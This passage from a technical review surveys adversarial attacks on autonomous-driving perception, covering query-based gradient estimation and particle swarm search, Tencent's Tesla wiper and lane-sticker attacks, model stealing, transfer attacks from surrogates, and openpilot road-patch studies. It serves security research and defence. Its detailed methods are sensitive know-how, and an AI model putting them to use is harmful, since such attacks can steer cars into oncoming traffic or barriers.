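$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here eᵢ is a change to input i alone. Suppose an attacker doesn't know the formula of the toy sign reader, 4x₁ − 6x₂ + 1, but can read the probability it gives for a stop sign. With h = 0.01, raising the first pixel from 0.60 to 0.61 gives a loss of 0.497, and lowering it to 0.59 gives 0.529. The difference of −0.032, divided by 0.02, is −1.6. Two more trials, on the second pixel, give 2.4. Four trials give the attacker the same gradient a white-box attacker would calculate from the weights.

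Real images have far more than two inputs. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) considers Inception-v3, an image network that takes colour images of 299 by 299 pixels. Each image consists of 268,203 numbers, so one full estimate takes 536,406 trials, or about four and a half hours at 30 milliseconds a trial, and some attacks need hundreds of steps. The ZOO attack needs fewer trials because it changes only a few inputs per step, starting with coarse alterations and concentrating on the pixels that matter most.

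Other methods don't estimate the gradient. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes one called SimBA. It picks a random direction, such as a single pixel, and tries a small step either way. It keeps the step that makes the correct answer less probable, then picks another direction.

Particle swarm optimisation searches with a whole population of candidates. The attacker starts with a set of random alterations, called particles, and tests them all. Each particle then moves towards the best alteration it has found so far and towards the best that any particle has found:

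$$v_k \leftarrow \omega v_k + c_1 r_1 (b_k - z_k) + c_2 r_2 (g - z_k), \qquad z_k \leftarrow z_k + v_k$$

where zₖ is the particle's current alteration, vₖ its movement, bₖ its own best and g the swarm's best. The constants ω, c₁ and c₂ set the strength of each pull, and r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose a particle brightens some pixel by 10 units, its own best attempt used 14 and the swarm's best used 30. If it has no momentum and covers half of each gap, it moves to 10 + 2 + 10 = 22. The cost of a round depends on the number of particles, however many pixels the image has. The swarm may miss the best possible alteration, but an attacker only needs one that works.

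All these methods work best with a graded answer. If the toy reader reported only "stop sign" or nothing, the four small trials above would all give the same result, and the estimated gradient would be zero. The attacker would have to make larger changes until the answer flipped. Brightening the second pixel alone flips the answer after a change of 0.067, and darkening the first alone flips it after 0.1, so the second pixel matters one and a half times as much. To find each of those points to within 0.001 by repeatedly halving a range of 0.2, the attacker would need about eight trials for each pixel instead of two.

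### What a car lets an attacker observe

*How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) names autonomous vehicles as a critical use of deep learning and calls query-only access to a model a realistic scenario. Such access is realistic for a web service or a phone app, where a user can submit any image and get an answer, often with a confidence score. A car doesn't offer this access, because its images arrive through its cameras and the network's answers go to other software.

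| Where the attacker looks | What a trial shows | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the car's computer | a score, or a map of likely lane lines | control of the software |
| On the dashboard or central screen | an icon, or a drawn lane line | a seat in the car |
| At the car's movements | wiping, braking or steering | a view of the car |

A dashboard icon appears only after the tracking software has accepted a detection, so the display stays blank whether an attempt almost worked or came nowhere close. Many cars also store the signs they detect, so an icon left over from one trial can spoil the next. The car's movements are even harder to interpret because they also depend on the planning software and the driver's settings.

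### Tencent's experiments on a Tesla

The clearest example of a query attack on a production car is still Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019). The team worked on a Model S running software version 2018.6.1. It had root access because it had earlier broken into Autopilot over a mobile or Wi-Fi connection. The unencrypted firmware included a file that described the layers of the neural network that detects rain.

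Even so, the team treated the network as a black box. Tesla had converted the network's calculations from 32-bit decimals to 8-bit whole numbers to make them faster, and had compiled some custom layers into code for the graphics processor. Researchers have since worked out how other compiled networks store their weights, so the team could probably have overcome these obstacles with more effort. Because the team knew part of the architecture, its position was closer to grey-box than to black-box.

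The team began with the windscreen wipers. Traditional automatic wipers use an optical sensor, but Tesla used a fisheye camera and a separate small network that produces a rain score between 0 and 1. Other software checks this score against a threshold, for example 0.25, and sets the wiper speed. The team intercepted each image just before it reached the network, substituted one of its own and read the resulting score.

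The first attempts used ZOO and an attack based on a substitute model. Both were too slow because each trial meant uploading data to the car and waiting at least one second for a result. The camera's images have 1280 by 960 pixels and one number per pixel, or 1,228,800 numbers. A full two-sided gradient estimate for a single step of the attack would take about 2.46 million trials, or 28 days at one trial per second. Changing the image in a 32 by 32 grid of blocks would cut each estimate to 2,048 trials, or 34 minutes, but thirty steps would still take 17 hours.

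The team switched to a swarm of 50 noise patterns. At one second per trial, a round takes about 50 seconds, and thirty rounds would take 25 minutes. One run of several rounds raised the rain score of a dry image from 0.0113 to 0.8204, although a person could hardly tell the original and altered images apart. When the team fed the altered image to the car with the automatic wipers on, the wipers started moving very fast.

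This attack still depended on changing the image inside the computer. Confining the noise to a patch lowered the score, but it stayed above the threshold, and the team could not reproduce the patch's shape and brightness accurately in the real world. The team therefore placed a television where the fisheye camera could see it and ran the search on the images it displayed. The car's camera photographed each candidate, so every trial included the lens distortion and Tesla's preprocessing, and the team didn't have to model either. Scattered black and white specks barely raised the score, perhaps because the camera could not resolve them. Worley noise, a computer-graphics texture that can resemble stone or water, had the same effect as sprinkling water on the windscreen.

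Lane lines are a more serious target because Autosteer, the function that keeps the car in its lane, relies on them. Strong digital noise around a line hid it from the network, but weaker noise barely affected detection. Patches on a real road removed the left line from the car's display, but the team thought a driver would be bound to notice them. The team suspected that lines were hard to hide because Tesla had trained the network on many broken and partly covered ones.

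A network that detects incomplete lane lines may also detect false ones. When the team added three tiny squares to a camera image, the network detected a lane with high confidence. The team then put small stickers on the road at an intersection. With Autosteer on, the car treated the stickers as a continuation of its lane and drove into the oncoming lane.

None of these finished attacks required breaking into the target car, because a television or a sticker works from outside. Root access mattered during development, when the team needed the internal scores to guide its search. An attacker could do that work on one car and use the result against others with the same software. (The team also steered the car with a gamepad, but that did require a compromised Autopilot computer.)

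Tencent Keen Security Lab published Tesla's replies alongside a summary of the work. Tesla said that drivers would not face a television directly in front of the windscreen, that the automatic wiper setting was still a test version and that drivers could set the wipers by hand. It called the lane attack "not a real-world concern" because a driver can easily override Autopilot and should always be ready to. Tesla did not dispute in these replies that the wiper and lane attacks had worked. It also said it had fixed the main weakness behind the gamepad demonstration in 2017 and 2018, before the lab reported that research.

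### Searching for stickers instead of pixels

Members of the same laboratory and two universities returned to this car model and software version in Jing, Tang and colleagues (2021), *Too Good to Be Safe*. They described each sticker by its length, width, position and brightness, used the geometry of the camera to draw it into the image, and read the resulting lane map from the graphics processor's memory. A candidate's score was the visibility of the false lane divided by the visibility of the sticker:

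$$S = \frac{V_{\text{lane}}}{V_{\text{sticker}}}$$

For a single sticker at a fixed angle, this reduced the search from more than a million pixels to five numbers. A two-sided gradient estimate would take only ten trials, but it would often be useless because the score is zero whenever no lane appears. A population spread over many positions has a better chance of finding a sticker that works. Particle swarm optimisation found the highest scores of the five search methods the researchers compared.

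The best stickers were long and thin. In one test image, a mark 1 cm wide and 92 cm long, only slightly brighter than the road, was enough to create a false lane. On a real road, the researchers used white stickers 1 cm wide. At a crossroads, the car followed the false lane and ended up 5.1 metres off course, in the oncoming lane. It was in Autosteer, averaging more than 40 km/h, and nobody intervened.

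Jing and colleagues use this test to answer the argument that a driver can take over. They calculate that the car needs 0.918 seconds to move 5.1 metres off course, while drivers take 1.20 to 1.35 seconds to react to something unexpected. But their calculation is for a car travelling at 40 km/h and already pointing 30 degrees away from its proper direction. A real car has to turn first, so the driver would have longer than they suggest. Their other argument, that people pay less attention while the car is steering itself, doesn't depend on this calculation. Tesla confirmed that the attack could change the car's behaviour, repeated that drivers must pay full attention and mentioned no plan to fix the vulnerability.

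Tesla later encrypted the weights, but this may not prevent this kind of search, because the main operating system may still pass images to the neural-network processor and receive its outputs. If so, an attacker with root access could repeat the experiment without decrypting the network.

Without any internal access, the search becomes far slower. Suppose an attacker shows each candidate on a roadside screen and drives past to see whether an icon appears. If each pass takes two minutes, one round of 50 candidates takes 100 minutes. If none produces an icon, they all score zero and the swarm has nothing to move towards. Driving past each candidate ten times and counting the successes would give a graded score, but one round would take almost 17 hours. The equivalent method for road markings is to place them by hand and watch the car, which Jing and colleagues rejected as too laborious and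 prone to error.

### Copying a model from its answers

Queries can also serve to build a copy of the model. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed how much an exact confidence score gives away. For a model like the toy sign reader, the logistic formula can be reversed, and each answer becomes an equation:

$$w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + b = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

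There are three unknowns, so three queries are enough. With both pixels at 0, the reader gives a probability of 0.731, so the score is 1 and b = 1. With only the first pixel at 1, the probability is 0.9933 and the score is 5, so w₁ = 4. With only the second pixel at 1, the probability is 0.0067 and the score is −5, so w₂ = −6. The attacker now has the whole model and can compute white-box attacks on it.

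The same idea works on small neural networks, although the equations are harder to solve. Tramèr and colleagues copied a network with 2,225 parameters using 11,125 queries, and the copy agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of test inputs. Amazon's online service took a tenth of a second to answer each query, and at that rate the copying would take less than 19 minutes. When a service returned only the chosen category, with no confidence score, their attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries. A modern image network can have millions of parameters. At the same five queries per parameter, copying one with 5.3 million would take about 26.5 million queries, or ten months at one per second.

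An attacker who only wants adversarial examples doesn't need such an exact copy. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) trained a substitute using only the category the target assigned to each image. They had the target label a few example images and trained a small network on the results. They then used that network's gradients to alter each image in a direction that changed the network's output, and had the target label the new images too. Each repetition doubled the training set and brought the substitute's boundaries between categories closer to the target's.

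The researchers tried this on a network for reading handwritten digits hosted by an online service, MetaMind. They drew 100 digits by hand and expanded them to 6,400 images over six rounds. The substitute read only 67% of ordinary test digits correctly, yet MetaMind's network misread 78.72% of the adversarial examples made with it. When they started with 150 digits from a standard collection instead, it misread 84.24%. They also trained a traffic-sign network to use as a target, and 64% to 69% of the examples succeeded against it with alterations that the researchers considered hard for a person to notice. Using examples made with the substitute against the target is a transfer attack, which doesn't require the substitute to be especially accurate.

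The traffic-sign test started with 500 or 1,000 images, and doubling those sets six times gives 32,000 or 64,000. At a tenth of a second per image, an online service could label 32,000 images in under an hour, but someone driving past a screen every two minutes would need 44 days of continuous driving. Many of the answers would be useless, because a car displays only certain kinds of sign and shows the same blank space for everything else. The images would also pass through the lens and preprocessing, so the attacker would not know exactly what the network received. A car's owner can run as many trials as time allows, but an owner who gains root access to speed them up may also be able to try to extract the weights directly.

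### Query attacks in 2025 and 2026

No query attack on a commercial driver-assistance system seems to have been published in 2025 or 2026. Researchers have continued to reduce the number of trials needed, though mostly on much smaller problems. *GRAPE* (2026) uses a statistical model of earlier results to choose the next trial. Its tests attacked networks that classify handwritten digits and tiny photographs, searching over 784 and 1,024 numbers respectively, whereas a single image from the Tesla's camera contains about 1.2 million. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) names long query times as an obstacle to NES, another method that estimates gradients from trials.

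The attack in *Beyond Crash* comes closest to using a car's movements as the response to a query. The attacker drives in front of the victim, tracks the victim's car with cameras or lidar, and changes the patch on a screen at the rear of the attacker's car according to how the victim's car moves. The attack targets cars whose driving decisions depend mainly on a front-facing camera.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether patterns resembling logos or graffiti could fool the sign readers of two production car brands, and reported a success rate of 97% (*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*). However, they designed the patterns using models they already had, and used the cars only to check whether the patterns worked.

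## Building the attack on a different model

An attacker can avoid slow trials on a car by computing the attack on a surrogate model, a network the attacker has, and then using the result against the car. This is called a transfer attack, and it requires neither the target's weights nor any response from the target. But it works only if the two networks make the same mistakes, and experiments from 2026 have given conflicting results about how often driving networks do.

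### Why two networks share weaknesses

Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, reports that different models often get many of the same inputs wrong. This is partly because networks that learn the same task from similar data come to rely on similar features. Two sign readers trained on American roads will probably both use the red colour and eight-sided outline of a stop sign, so an alteration that disturbs the outline can mislead both. They may also learn the same accidental clues, such as a sign's position if most stop signs in both sets of photographs stand on the right.

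Shared components are another reason. Developers often start with a public image encoder, the part of a network that turns pixels into features, and build the rest of the model around it. One example is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions. If an alteration scrambles the features an encoder produces, every model built on that encoder receives scrambled features.

The two networks don't have to agree closely. Take again the linear model with 338,688 inputs and weights of equal size, and suppose the surrogate's gradient has the correct sign for a share p of the inputs. If the attacker moves every input the way the surrogate indicates, the target's score moves

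$$(2p - 1) \times 338{,}688$$

times as far as it does when one input changes, because each wrong move cancels a right one. A white-box attacker has p = 1. With p = 0.6 the score moves only a fifth as far, but that is still 116 times as far as a random pattern typically moves it. Even 51% agreement does about 12 times better than chance. In this simple model, an attacker with 60% agreement could match the white-box attack by changing every pixel five times as much, so the size of the permitted change matters a great deal.

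A surrogate can be more useful to an attacker than the target itself, because some training methods leave the target with gradients that give little guidance. Papernot shows an example in which alterations computed on a different network raised such a target's loss more than alterations computed on the target directly.

### Attacking several surrogates at once

An attack computed on one surrogate partly exploits quirks that no other network has. To favour shared weaknesses, the attacker can raise the loss on several surrogates together:

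$$\max_{\delta} \; \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i \, \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} L_i\big(f_i(T_k(x+\delta)),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here δ is the alteration, f₁ to fₘ are the surrogates, and Lᵢ is the loss of surrogate i. The weights aᵢ keep a surrogate with a naturally large loss from dominating. Each Tₖ is a random change of scale, crop or brightness, and ε limits the change to any one pixel. At each step, the attacker computes a gradient on each surrogate, adds the gradients up and uses the sum to adjust the image.

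In the linear example, adding the surrogates' gradients amounts to a majority vote on the sign for each pixel. If three surrogates each have 60% of the signs right and make their errors independently, the majority is right 64.8% of the time, and the score moves about 30% as far as under a white-box attack, up from 20% with one surrogate. With five surrogates, it moves about 37% as far. Real surrogates don't make independent errors, and three networks built on the same encoder will often be wrong about the same pixels, so the attacker gains more from surrogates that differ from one another.

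With this method, the attacker doesn't need the target's weights or training data. The attacker doesn't need the exact architecture either if one of the surrogates is similar enough, but can't tell in advance whether one is. Random changes of scale and crop make the attack less sensitive to a wrong guess about preprocessing, but they don't help if, say, the target also takes in earlier frames and the surrogates don't. The logic after the network is as much of an obstacle as before, because a surrogate doesn't include a particular car's tracking or its memory for signs. An attacker with no car to test on won't know whether the attack works until using it.

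### Four planners and twelve pairs

The clearest evidence that transfer can fail comes from *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, June 2026). Its attack, DERAIL, targets planners that score a fixed list of candidate paths and choose the highest-scoring one, so a small change in the scores can replace a safe path with a dangerous one. The team tested DERAIL on four research planners. DiffusionDrive starts from 20 candidate paths and refines them before choosing. The other three, GTRS-DP, GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense, belong to one family and choose among 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 paths respectively.

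The images came from NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded city driving. It simulates the path a planner chooses and scores it from 0 to 1, giving 0 if the car causes a collision or leaves the road. When DERAIL had full access to a planner and made a new alteration for each image, it cut average scores by 40 to 80%. No pixel changed by more than 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range.

To test transfer, the researchers computed one fixed pattern using each of the four planners, added it to every front-camera image and ran the other three planners on the altered images. This gave 12 pairs of source and target planners. The pattern was added digitally, so a real attacker would have to change the images inside the car.

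For the six pairs that combine DiffusionDrive with a GTRS planner, the paper describes transfer as near zero but gives no figures. Patterns transferred somewhat between GTRS planners. The pattern computed on GTRS-DP lowered that planner's score from 0.87 to 0.09, but it lowered GTRS-Dense's score only from 0.86 to 0.78 and GTRS-Aug's from 0.84 to 0.80. The pattern computed on GTRS-Dense lowered that planner's score from 0.86 to 0.57 and GTRS-DP's from 0.87 to 0.81.

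Bouzidi and colleagues call these transferred effects modest but statistically meaningful, though the effects may be based on few events. The collision rates are all multiples of 1/79, which suggests that the test used 79 scenes. If so, the pattern from GTRS-DP raised GTRS-Dense's collisions from five to eight.

The researchers attribute the partial transfer to shared parts. The GTRS planners have the same type of image encoder, the same preprocessing and the same module for building a bird's-eye view. DiffusionDrive has a different encoder. Both families crop the images from three cameras and join them into a strip of 3,136 by 844 pixels. DiffusionDrive shrinks the strip to 1,024 by 256, so each resulting pixel covers about ten original ones. The GTRS planners shrink it to 2,048 by 512, so each covers about two and a half. Fine noise that survives one reduction may largely disappear in the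 other.

Bouzidi and colleagues conclude that the variety of current designs is "a meaningful, if unintentional, barrier to black-box adversarial attacks". Their results support this for faint pixel noise, but can't show which difference provides the barrier, because the encoder, picture size and method of choosing a path all change between the families. The results suggest that similar training data isn't enough for an attack to transfer, since researchers developed all four planners on the same benchmark.

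### Experiments that report transfer

Two months earlier, *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* reported nearly the opposite. The researchers tested Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, three models that combine an image encoder with a language model and recommend driving actions in words. They computed a printable patch for each model with about 6,000 queries, then showed each patch to the other two models in a driving simulator.

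In the bus-shelter scene described earlier, the models the patches were made for (the source models) recommended the intended unsafe action in 72 to 84% of frames, and the other models did so in 58 to 72%. In a second scene, a roadside billboard was meant to make a car travelling at 85 km/h turn right into a concrete barrier. The rates were 74 to 86% on the source models and 62 to 74% on the others.

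The study also optimised one patch on all three models together. In the bus-shelter scene, it succeeded in 64% of frames against Dolphins, 70% against OmniDrive and 64% against LeapVAD. For each model, a patch computed on just one of the other two did slightly better (65%, 72% and 69%). This is a disappointing result for combining surrogates, though a joint patch may need a longer search. The result also doesn't show whether the joint patch would transfer to a new model, because it was tested only on the models used to optimise it. Bouzidi and colleagues recommend combining surrogates to overcome the barrier they found, but they don't report testing this.

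Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali (2026), in *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models*, attacked models that describe driving videos. Their attack first uses an image-and-text model called TCL as the surrogate to alter the vehicles and other objects in selected frames so that they no longer match a caption of the scene. It then uses a video encoder called LanguageBind to alter the regions where objects move and so break the continuity between frames.

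The attack was again tested digitally, against two general models, Video-LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL, and the driving model Dolphins. On 800 dashcam videos, its success rates were 71%, 84% and 46% respectively. On 85 scenes from the nuScenes dataset, they were 83%, 97% and 47%. The surrogates have no success rate because they don't write descriptions. Two standard gradient attacks computed on TCL did worse on the dashcam videos, with success rates of 18 to 35% for the one-step method and 36 to 47% for the iterative one.

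Adversarial Flow Matching, the grey-box attack by Zeng and colleagues, transferred more often from TransFuser to SimLingo than from SimLingo to TransFuser. SimLingo is a driving model that includes a language model, while TransFuser combines camera images with lidar. An attack counted as successful if the planned path led to a collision, left the road or strayed too far from the lane. With gradients from the model under attack, the method succeeded in 86 to 87% of cases on SimLingo and 69 to 88% on TransFuser. Images computed on SimLingo succeeded against TransFuser in 12.8% of cases, and images computed on TransFuser succeeded against SimLingo in 46.7%. The researchers made these comparisons digitally, on images from a simulator.

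*Beyond Crash*, which describes the attack from a screen on the car in front, tested transfer between versions of one driving model, TCP. Its researchers computed patches on one version and used them in a simulator against two others. All three versions have the same type of image encoder, but the targets differ in the size of a later component and in the layers that produce driving commands. On four routes, the targets followed the attacker's chosen route for 79 to 100% of its length. The average was 93% over 39 routes when the attacker had the target's own version. The researchers also steered a toy car with a phone screen, but they don't present that as a test of transfer.

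| Study | Source and target | Test | Result on source | Result on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouzidi and colleagues | GTRS-DP to GTRS-Dense | digital | score falls by 0.78 | score falls by 0.09 |
| Bouzidi and colleagues | between DiffusionDrive and GTRS | digital | large fall in score | almost no fall |
| *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* | Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, bus-shelter scene | simulated patch | 72–84% of frames | 58–72% of frames |
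| Bin Jahlan and colleagues | TCL and LanguageBind to three video models | digital | none | 46–84% of dashcam videos |
| Zeng and colleagues | SimLingo to TransFuser | digital | 86–87% | 12.8% |
| Zeng and colleagues | TransFuser to SimLingo | digital | 69–88% | 46.7% |
| *Beyond Crash* | one version of TCP to two others | simulated screen | 93% of route | 79–100% of route |

All of these targets are research models. A later section covers attacks that researchers carried over to commercial cars.

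### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from what each study counts as success. Bin Jahlan and colleagues compare a model's descriptions before and after the attack, and count the attack as successful when the two share fewer than half of their distinct words. Suppose a model first writes "The car slows down for the red light" and then "The vehicle brakes because the signal is red". These sentences share only two of their 12 distinct words, an overlap of 17%, so the attack would count as successful although the meaning is the same. The one-step attack's much lower success rates suggest that the full method does disturb the models, but the measure can't show how often the models misjudged the road.

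DERAIL's own success rate is just as lenient, because it counts any fall in the driving score as a success. By that measure, attacks transferred from GTRS-DP to GTRS-Aug succeeded 100% of the time, although the score fell by less than 0.05. A random texture on the back of another vehicle also counted as a success in 42 to 55% of cases. If Bouzidi and colleagues had reported only this rate, their paper would seem to show excellent transfer within the GTRS family.

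The study of Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD uses a more meaningful measure, the share of frames in which a model makes a particular unsafe recommendation. But it doesn't report how often the models made that recommendation without a patch, or with a random one. If a model already recommended accelerating in 30% of frames, much of a 60% success rate would not be due to the attack. The study's headline transfer rates of 73 to 91% can also mislead. They divide success on the target model by success on the source model, so a patch that does poorly on its own model looks more transferable. OmniDrive's patches rank last by this ratio, yet they fooled the other models more often than Dolphins' patches did.

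In *Beyond Crash*, the attacker's route and the victim's original route start at the same place, so a car that ignored the screen would still complete part of the attacker's route. Because the attacker switches patches whenever the victim drifts off course, a patch that pushes the car only roughly in the right direction may be enough. This makes the attack more tolerant of poor transfer than a fixed pattern.

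The results of Zeng and colleagues have a different problem. They computed six attacks on TransFuser, and all six fooled SimLingo at similar rates, 45 to 51%. Yet one of them, which recolours the image, had fooled TransFuser itself in only 7 to 15% of cases. An alteration that barely affects the model it was computed on is unlikely to exploit a weakness that the two models share. More probably, almost any alteration of those images disturbs SimLingo. The 12.8% rate for attacks computed on SimLingo and tested on TransFuser is better evidence about transfer, and it is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that any driving model with a Transformer is highly susceptible to their attack.

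The size of the permitted change explains some of the remaining differences. Bin Jahlan and colleagues allowed changes of up to 32/255 in the first stage and 16/255 in the second, compared with 8/255 in DERAIL. Raising the limit made their attack more successful on all three targets. A patch has no such limit within its area, and large shapes survive rescaling better than fine noise does. Still, a larger change doesn't guarantee transfer. Zeng and colleagues tested one attack that altered the images far more visibly than their own method did, but it fooled TransFuser in only 8.4% of cases. TransFuser's lidar may have helped, since none of the attacks altered its lidar input, but it did not stop attacks computed on TransFuser itself.

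Alterations that resemble ordinary changes in a scene may also depend less on one network's details. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) tested images altered to fool a model that draws road maps on VAD, a separate planner, treating its weights as unknown. Realistic changes to the scene shifted VAD's path more than pixel noise or patches did in one of two kinds of attack. In the other, which inserts false road boundaries, all three methods shifted it by 0.44 to 0.45 metres on average. The paper calls these results preliminary evidence.

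Attacks also seem more likely to transfer between closely related models, but faint noise does not always transfer even then. Transfer was strong between the versions of TCP, which are closely related. DERAIL's patterns transferred weakly between related models and hardly at all between families. *UniAda* found weak transfer between two closely related driving networks, CILRS and CILR, with all three of the attacks it compared. Like DERAIL, those attacks changed pixels throughout the image.

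The most popular explanation for strong transfer is a shared image encoder. The study of Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD attributes 77 to 82% of the models' vulnerability to their encoders. It found the strongest transfer between Dolphins and LeapVAD, whose encoders it describes as based on CLIP. That pair's average ratio was about 0.87, against 0.83 for LeapVAD and OmniDrive. Each success rate behind these ratios comes from only five drives of 8 to 12 frames, so the gap could easily be due to chance. OmniDrive's encoder, EVA-CLIP, is also related to CLIP, so the study had no model with an unrelated encoder for comparison.

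The results of Bin Jahlan and colleagues don't fit the explanation well. Their second surrogate, LanguageBind, extends the same CLIP encoder that Dolphins uses, yet Dolphins was the hardest of the three models to fool. Qwen2.5-VL, whose developers trained their own encoder, was the easiest. The researchers suggest that training on driving scenes made Dolphins more robust. Dolphins may also have seemed robust because it describes most scenes in similar phrases, which would keep the word overlap high even when the attack had changed what the model perceived.

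### Secret architectures and unusual ones

These experiments varied how similar the models were, not what the attacker knew about the target, so they don't directly test the view of Marchiori and colleagues that access to the architecture is the most critical aspect of defence. A pattern computed on GTRS-DP has the same effect on DiffusionDrive whether or not DiffusionDrive's design is public. Knowing the target's architecture helps a transfer attacker only in choosing a surrogate.

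If a manufacturer builds its network on a common encoder, keeping the encoder secret protects the network only until somebody guesses or leaks it. An attacker can guess one such as ResNet-34, which both DiffusionDrive and TCP use, or work through a short list of popular encoders. Once the attacker has a suitable surrogate, computing a patch is quick. Bouzidi and colleagues needed 10 to 15 minutes on one consumer graphics card, so patches for 20 surrogates would take at most five hours. Training a planner around each encoder would take far longer, unless public planners that use those encoders already exist.

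An unusual architecture could still resist transferred attacks after its design became known, because the attacker would have no existing similar model to use and would have to train one on suitable driving data. Even then, the results within the GTRS family suggest that a network with the same encoder design but a different training history may be only a moderately good surrogate for attacks that use faint noise. An unusual architecture would not protect against someone who had extracted the weights, since a white-box attack doesn't depend on resemblance to any other model.

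To hinder transferred attacks, the unusual part of a model would also have to be one that those attacks depend on. GTRS-DP and GTRS-Dense choose their paths in quite different ways, but patterns still transferred between them to some extent, probably because their encoders and preprocessing are alike. A manufacturer that put a novel planner on top of a public encoder might therefore gain little. Designing and training a new encoder means giving up the enormous image collections used to train the public ones, which could make the car worse at recognising unusual objects. That would be a large sacrifice for protection that researchers have so far observed mainly against faint digital noise.

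A better-controlled experiment would train several planners on the same data, some with a shared encoder and some with different ones, and attack them all with the same printed patch. It would score their driving and include a random patch for comparison. A manufacturer can do part of this privately by computing patches on public models and testing them on its own network.

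## When the driving model, or a close relative, is public

An attacker needs a surrogate only if they can't get the real network. Some driving software used on public roads is free to download with its trained network included, so anyone can compute a white-box attack on it without breaking into a car. Carmakers can also use large public driving models to train smaller, private ones. The public model may resemble the private network more closely than an unrelated research model does, which would make it a better surrogate.

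### Openpilot

Openpilot is open-source driver assistance software from the American company Comma.ai. An owner mounts the company's device behind the windscreen and plugs it into the car's diagnostic port. The software then steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* that openpilot has more than 10,000 active users and has driven over 100 million miles. Its network takes in camera images and produces 6,472 numbers, including the positions of the lane lines and the vehicle ahead.

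An attacker can download each new version of openpilot as soon as its users can, so the attacker's copy can always be current. The users' main protection is their small number. Zhou and colleagues estimate that over 17 million cars have driver assistance, while *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) puts the figure at over 300 million. Openpilot therefore accounts for somewhere between one in 1,700 and one in 30,000 of these cars. An attacker who put a patch on a busy road would fool very few cars, though this wouldn't matter to someone targeting a particular owner.

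### The Dirty Road Patch

In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) used full access to openpilot to design a patch that steers a car out of its lane. The patch looks like a dirty road repair. It contains only shades of grey, is always darker than the real lane lines and leaves them visible.

Fooling the network on one camera image barely moves the car. Openpilot can change the steering angle by at most 0.25 degrees every hundredth of a second, and a new image arrives every twentieth of a second. An error on one image can therefore turn the steering by at most 1.25 degrees, which moves a car travelling at 45 mph about 0.3 millimetres sideways. The patch has to fool the network on many images in a row, and each success moves the car, which changes the next image. Testing every candidate patch on a road would take far too long, so the researchers calculated where the car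 would go after each image and redrew the recorded road from that position.

They also had to choose a quantity to optimise. They used how far the detected lane bent to one side rather than the steering angle, because the software that turns lane lines into steering commands doesn't provide a usable gradient. Computing the gradient of the lane's bend through the network required the weights.

The researchers counted an attack as a success if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, their figure for a driver's average reaction time. To do so, the car had to move 0.735 metres sideways on a highway or 0.285 metres on a local road. In 80 scenarios built from recordings of real drives, the attack succeeded more than 97.5% of the time and took less than 0.903 seconds on average, or about 18 camera images. That average is also below the shorter reaction times that Jing and colleagues used in their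 study of road stickers.

In a simulator, the attack always made the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck. The researchers also tried it in a real car, which hit dummy obstacles in all ten trials although its automatic emergency braking was on. They fed a recorded attack into the car's software, so the test shows what the car does once the network has been fooled, but not that a printed patch on that road would have fooled it.

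Sato and colleagues assumed that an attacker could learn just as much about a closed system by buying or renting the car and reverse engineering it. They cited Tencent's work on Tesla as a demonstration, but Tencent's team still treated the rain-detection network as a black box. The assumption is safe for openpilot but much less certain for a closed car.

### How safety systems blunt the attacks

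Zhou and colleagues attacked openpilot's adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. Their attack alters the camera images while the car is moving, making it accelerate towards that vehicle. It recalculates the alteration as the other vehicle's size and position in the image change, and is timed for the moments when a false distance is most dangerous. The attacker must control the images inside the device, and the researchers gained that control through a malicious software update. Someone with that much access could send false acceleration commands directly, but the researchers argue that drivers and safety systems would notice those sooner.

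The researchers tested the attack on a real car, on recorded driving and in a simulator. In four high-risk scenarios with no driver or safety system to intervene, it succeeded every time, about 1.9 times as often as a standard gradient attack. When they added a simulated driver, collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, it still succeeded 82.6% of the time, while these safeguards stopped every standard attack. The comparison suggests that timing and adaptation matter a great deal when a driver or safety system can intervene.

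Chen and colleagues examined the safeguards more closely, using openpilot version 0.9.7 in a simulator. They altered the network's outputs directly instead of showing it patches. The alterations matched those that earlier studies had achieved with patches on the road or on the back of the vehicle ahead. This is a sensible way to test what happens after a successful attack, but it doesn't measure how easily a patch would fool that version's network.

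They simulated emergency braking in three ways: switched off, using the same corrupted data as openpilot, and using its own sensor. Their braking system acts on the time to collision, which is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed. For a car travelling at 50 mph behind one travelling at 30 mph, the system starts to brake when the time to collision falls below 5.9 seconds, at a distance of about 53 metres. If a patch adds 15 metres to the measured distance, braking starts at a true distance of about 38 metres. That still leaves enough room in this mild case, but a larger error or a sudden stop ahead would leave less.

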